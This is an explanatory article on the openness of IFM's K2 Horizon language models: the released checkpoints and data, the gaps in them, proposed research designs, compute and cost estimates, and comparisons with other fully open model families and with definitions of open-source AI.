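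IFM's list of released files also lacks optimiser states and a record of the order of the training data, though the first K2 release included such a record. An optimiser state holds the running averages that the training program keeps for every parameter. Without it, researchers can't resume a run exactly, but they can still continue training from a checkpoint. IFM did this when it changed the 375B-A23B's data partway through pre-training, keeping only the weights and raising the learning rate back to its peak over 1,000 steps.

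### Availability in September

At the launch, MBZUAI said every model was released with its weights, code, training data and methodology. IFM's founder told Reuters that the release would let researchers retrace the models' development and reproduce the results. In its own announcement, IFM promised only "training data or detailed data-construction recipes".

Much of this material was not yet available. The German site KIberblick reported in *K2 Horizon: sechs Modelle unter Apache 2.0* (2026) that the two datasets linked from the model cards were inaccessible when it checked on 4 September. Those datasets had different names from the five that IFM listed in November. At least one of the five, *SFT-Reasoning*, already had a page, but a copy from 3 September shows a description and no data files that Hugging Face could detect.

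The model cards were also inconsistent. IFM described the 7B's training data and code as public, but wrote on the 0.9B's card that they "will be made public". Releases of the larger models needed for controlled comparisons were less complete. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, only the final checkpoint of that model had been released. In *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, IFM offered an early version of the 32B and promised the final one later.

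MBZUAI's claim was therefore premature in September. In November, IFM linked each item on its list to a public file, including 380 checkpoints across the six models.

### Data offered only as pipelines

IFM's mid-training and post-training data contain 106 million documents and agent recordings, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. Researchers can run the published pipelines to make similar data, but they won't get the same text, because the teacher models' output is partly random and the roughly 5 million web searches IFM used to find source material would return different pages today.

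Outsiders therefore can't search these data for test questions. This matters most for SWE-bench Verified, where the 3.7B and 7B models have their largest leads. IFM built much of its coding data from merged GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted), and the benchmark's bugs and fixes come from the same kind of source. With the files, anyone could check whether the training data included the benchmark's 500 fixes or close copies of them.

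Researchers also can't trace an agent's habit to particular demonstrations, or remove one group of demonstrations and repeat the original fine-tuning without it. They could compare two newly generated datasets, but neither would be the one used to train the released model.

IFM was more open with its previous model. The *K2-V2* collection includes the mid-training data (2.87 billion rows) and the fine-tuning data (9.46 million rows).

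### When a skill appears

A researcher can run the same test on successive checkpoints to find out when a model learns something. Counting letters would be a good skill to study, because IFM added questions about letter counts to many of its web documents.

The researcher could write 1,000 new passages and ask every pre-training checkpoint of the 3.7B and 7B models how often a letter occurs in each passage. Recording the probability of the correct answer as well as the share of correct answers would help, since a skill that improves steadily can look sudden when only fully correct answers count. The two models were trained on the same corpus in different orders, so if both learned to count after about the same number of tokens, the cause would more likely be the general mix of data than one particular batch.

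*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used this kind of design on older models. It tested 27 checkpoints of Pythia, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 143,000, and 42 checkpoints of OLMo 3 across three training stages. Closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because models learn basic grammar very quickly.

The K2 Horizon checkpoints are less suitable for studying early learning. During training, IFM usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps for the long term, so the first for the 3.7B and 7B models would come after about 100 billion tokens. The published checkpoints are further apart. Even if all 70 of the 7B's checkpoints came from pre-training, they would be 313 billion tokens apart on average. The checkpoints should work better for studying skills that develop late, such as competition mathematics.

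The 375B-A23B's GPQA Diamond score rose from 70.7 after the first stage of mid-training to 84.9 after the fourth, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 89.1 to 89.5. Researchers could run both tests on the 7B at the same four points to see whether a small model also improves at reasoning without gaining much general knowledge. They should rerun the tests themselves instead of combining the pre-training and mid-training scores in IFM's logs, because IFM changed its test procedure between the two phases.

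### Scale with the data held fixed

Larger models are often trained on different data from smaller ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. K2 Horizon has two pairs of models that avoid this problem. The 7B and the 32B were trained on identical batches at every step of pre-training, and so were the 3.7B and the 36B-A4B.

| Score after mid-training | 7B | 32B | 3.7B | 36B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
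| Backbone parameters | 6.9 billion | 32.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 36.2 billion (4.7 billion active) |
| MMLU | 83.3 | 88.1 | 80.7 | 86.9 |
| BBH | 87.8 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 83.7 | 73.3 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 91.0 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 92.8 |

The 32B has a backbone 4.6 times as large as the 7B's. It scored almost ten points higher on GPQA Diamond but about the same on BBH and MBPP. This fits the small models' other scores, where a lack of parameters hurts science and factual knowledge most.

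A more direct study would measure how often a fact has to appear in the training data before each model learns it. The researcher would choose several thousand facts, count how many documents mention each one, and plot accuracy against that count for both models. If the 32B needed ten mentions where the 7B needed 100, the difference would measure how much the extra parameters help the model remember facts.

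Researchers can also compare the 3.7B with the 36B-A4B to see what the whole sparse design adds, but not how much any single feature contributes. The two models have the same vector width and learning rate, but the 36B-A4B has 12 more layers and features unique to it. It also stores almost ten times as many backbone parameters while using only 24% more for each token.

Both comparisons should use checkpoints from before post-training, because IFM used reinforcement learning on the smaller models but not the larger ones. Each model also has only one run, so small differences could be due to chance.

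The 0.9B model does not belong in these comparisons because any gap between it and the 3.7B could come from differences in training. The 0.9B was pre-trained on less than a quarter as many tokens, in a data mix whose proportions IFM does not give, and with a different learning-rate schedule.

Even their losses are not directly comparable. The 0.9B's smaller vocabulary splits text into more tokens, and a shorter token is usually easier to predict. Researchers can correct for this by measuring bits per byte:

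$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\log_2(\text{perplexity})}{\text{bytes per token}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 and an average token of 4 bytes has a loss of 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte. A model with a perplexity of 6 and an average token of 3 bytes has a loss of about 0.86 bits per byte, so it predicts the text less well despite its lower perplexity. Measuring loss per byte makes the models' losses comparable, but the models still differ in their training.

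### Tracing behaviour to data

IFM trained on mathematics solutions without checking their answers, on the theory that scattered errors do little harm. Outsiders can now test this theory by taking problems with known answers from Math-Reasoning, grading the teachers' solutions, and finding the types of problem on which the teachers often made the same mistake. They could then give new problems of those types to the 7B's last pre-training checkpoint. If it repeated the teachers' mistakes more often than a similar model trained on other data, the errors probably did harm.

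Using the last pre-training checkpoint matters because the final model could also have learned the mistakes from later data that nobody outside IFM can search.

For factual questions, IFM's Search360 tool finds passages by meaning, so it can also find paraphrases. One server with eight graphics processors answered about 19 queries a second. The index of 994 million documents covers only the higher-quality web text, so finding no match does not mean that the model was never trained on the information.

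Finding a matching document doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour either. In a controlled experiment, researchers would train two small models on the same data, except that one would see only solutions with correct answers. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 59 billion tokens, for example, would take about 370 hours on one Nvidia H200, or two days on a server with eight. A university group could afford this, and could use the same set-up to test whether Grouped RMSNorm makes training more stable.

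### Fine-tuning on one or a few processors

MBZUAI recommends the 3.7B to researchers as a "fine-tuning-friendly size", and its memory needs support this. Full fine-tuning normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the optimiser's two running averages. Training only low-rank adapters (LoRA), the kind IFM used for Uno, takes far less memory. The table assumes adapters of rank 16 and excludes the memory for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the text.

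| Model | Memory, full fine-tuning | Memory, LoRA | H200 time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 17 GB | 2.4 GB | 22 minutes |
| 3.7B | 81 GB | 11 GB | 1.6 hours |
| 7B | 144 GB | 19 GB | 2.9 hours |

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, which is enough for the 3.7B, but the 7B needs slightly more. The 0.9B fits on a 24 GB gaming graphics card, at least with short texts. The times are for full fine-tuning and assume the processor reaches 40% of its top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At the same rate, repeating the 7B's supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens would take at least 7,300 H200-hours.

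Reinforcement learning takes longer because the model has to write its own attempts. In a study with 200 training steps, 64 problems per step, 16 attempts per problem and 8,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write about 1.6 billion tokens. At the speeds IFM measured with 64 requests at a time, this would take about 47 hours on one H200 for the 0.9B and 127 hours for the 7B. Training would add about 6 hours for the 0.9B and 48 hours for the 7B, which would need a second processor to have enough memory.

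Researchers could use the intermediate checkpoints to test IFM's idea that a model with more varied reasoning in its training data gains more from reinforcement learning. They would run the same reinforcement learning from the end of pre-training and from the end of each mid-training stage. Before and after each run, they would compare how often the model succeeds in a single attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts, as IFM did for the 375B-A23B's office-work expert.

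A task that is rare in the training data would be best. IFEval-style instruction following would be a poor choice because IFM included 44 billion tokens of it in pre-training.

### The cost of repeating pre-training

At six operations per parameter per token, the 7B's pre-training took about 9.1 × 10²³ operations. A single H200 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need about 640,000 hours. The table also gives a higher estimate, which adds the operations for the model's output table and for comparing queries with keys over full 8,192-token sequences.

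| Model | Operations, simple rule | H200-hours, simple rule | H200-hours, higher estimate | Time on 64 H200s, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,000 | 31,000 | 12 days |
| 3.7B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 350,000 | 520,000 | 7.5 months |
| 7B | 9.1 × 10²³ | 640,000 | 850,000 | 14 months |

At an assumed price of $3 per H200-hour, the simple rule gives a pre-training cost of about $56,000 for the 0.9B, $1 million for the 3.7B and $1.9 million for the 7B. These figures exclude failed runs, storage, mid-training and post-training. A well-funded laboratory could therefore repeat the 0.9B's pre-training, but few universities could repeat the 7B's.

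IFM's account omits the data mix for the 0.9B model, so anyone repeating its pre-training would have to guess the proportions or ask IFM for them. Most academic groups will get more from continuing from an existing checkpoint. Training the 7B for another 10 billion tokens would take about 290 H200-hours, or a day and a half on eight H200s.

### Other fully open families

Other developers had already released models with their training data or the means to rebuild them.

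| Family | Developer and year | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion |
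| K2 Horizon 3.7B and 7B | IFM, 2026 | 3.7 and 7 billion | 22 trillion |

Pythia remains the cleanest set of models for studying scale. EleutherAI trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order and published checkpoints from the first few steps. But the models are too weak for research on long reasoning or agents.

OLMo 3 is the closest alternative to K2 Horizon. It also comes in 7B and 32B sizes, and the Allen Institute released its mid-training and post-training data as files. This makes OLMo 3 the better choice for tracing a finished model's behaviour to its data. Repeating its 7B pre-training would cost about a quarter as much as repeating that of K2 Horizon's 7B. K2 Horizon is more useful for studying very long training, large amounts of synthetic reasoning, or agentic data introduced before post-training.

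SmolLM3 is close in size to the K2 3.7B, and Hugging Face built it from public datasets. Apertus is a better starting point for multilingual research because its training data cover more than 1,000 languages.

No academic paper from outside IFM appears to have used the three small K2 Horizon models yet. The models are only three months old, and the complete set of files is even newer. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, from October, used Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

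### Definitions of open-source AI

Whether K2 Horizon counts as fully open depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data themselves. The 3.7B and 7B probably meet this standard, since IFM describes their data sources, proportions and pipelines in detail. The 0.9B is less certain to meet it because its data mix is missing.

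The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is stricter, as its highest class, Open Science, also requires the training datasets to be released. K2 Horizon does not meet this requirement on a strict reading, because IFM has not published its mid-training and post-training data or redistributed all of its pre-training data.

The European Open Source AI Index lists the data for the base model and the finished model separately. Its entry for IFM's earlier K2 Think V2 links to published files for both. This distinction would also suit K2 Horizon, whose pre-training is much more open than the later training that made the models good at agentic work.
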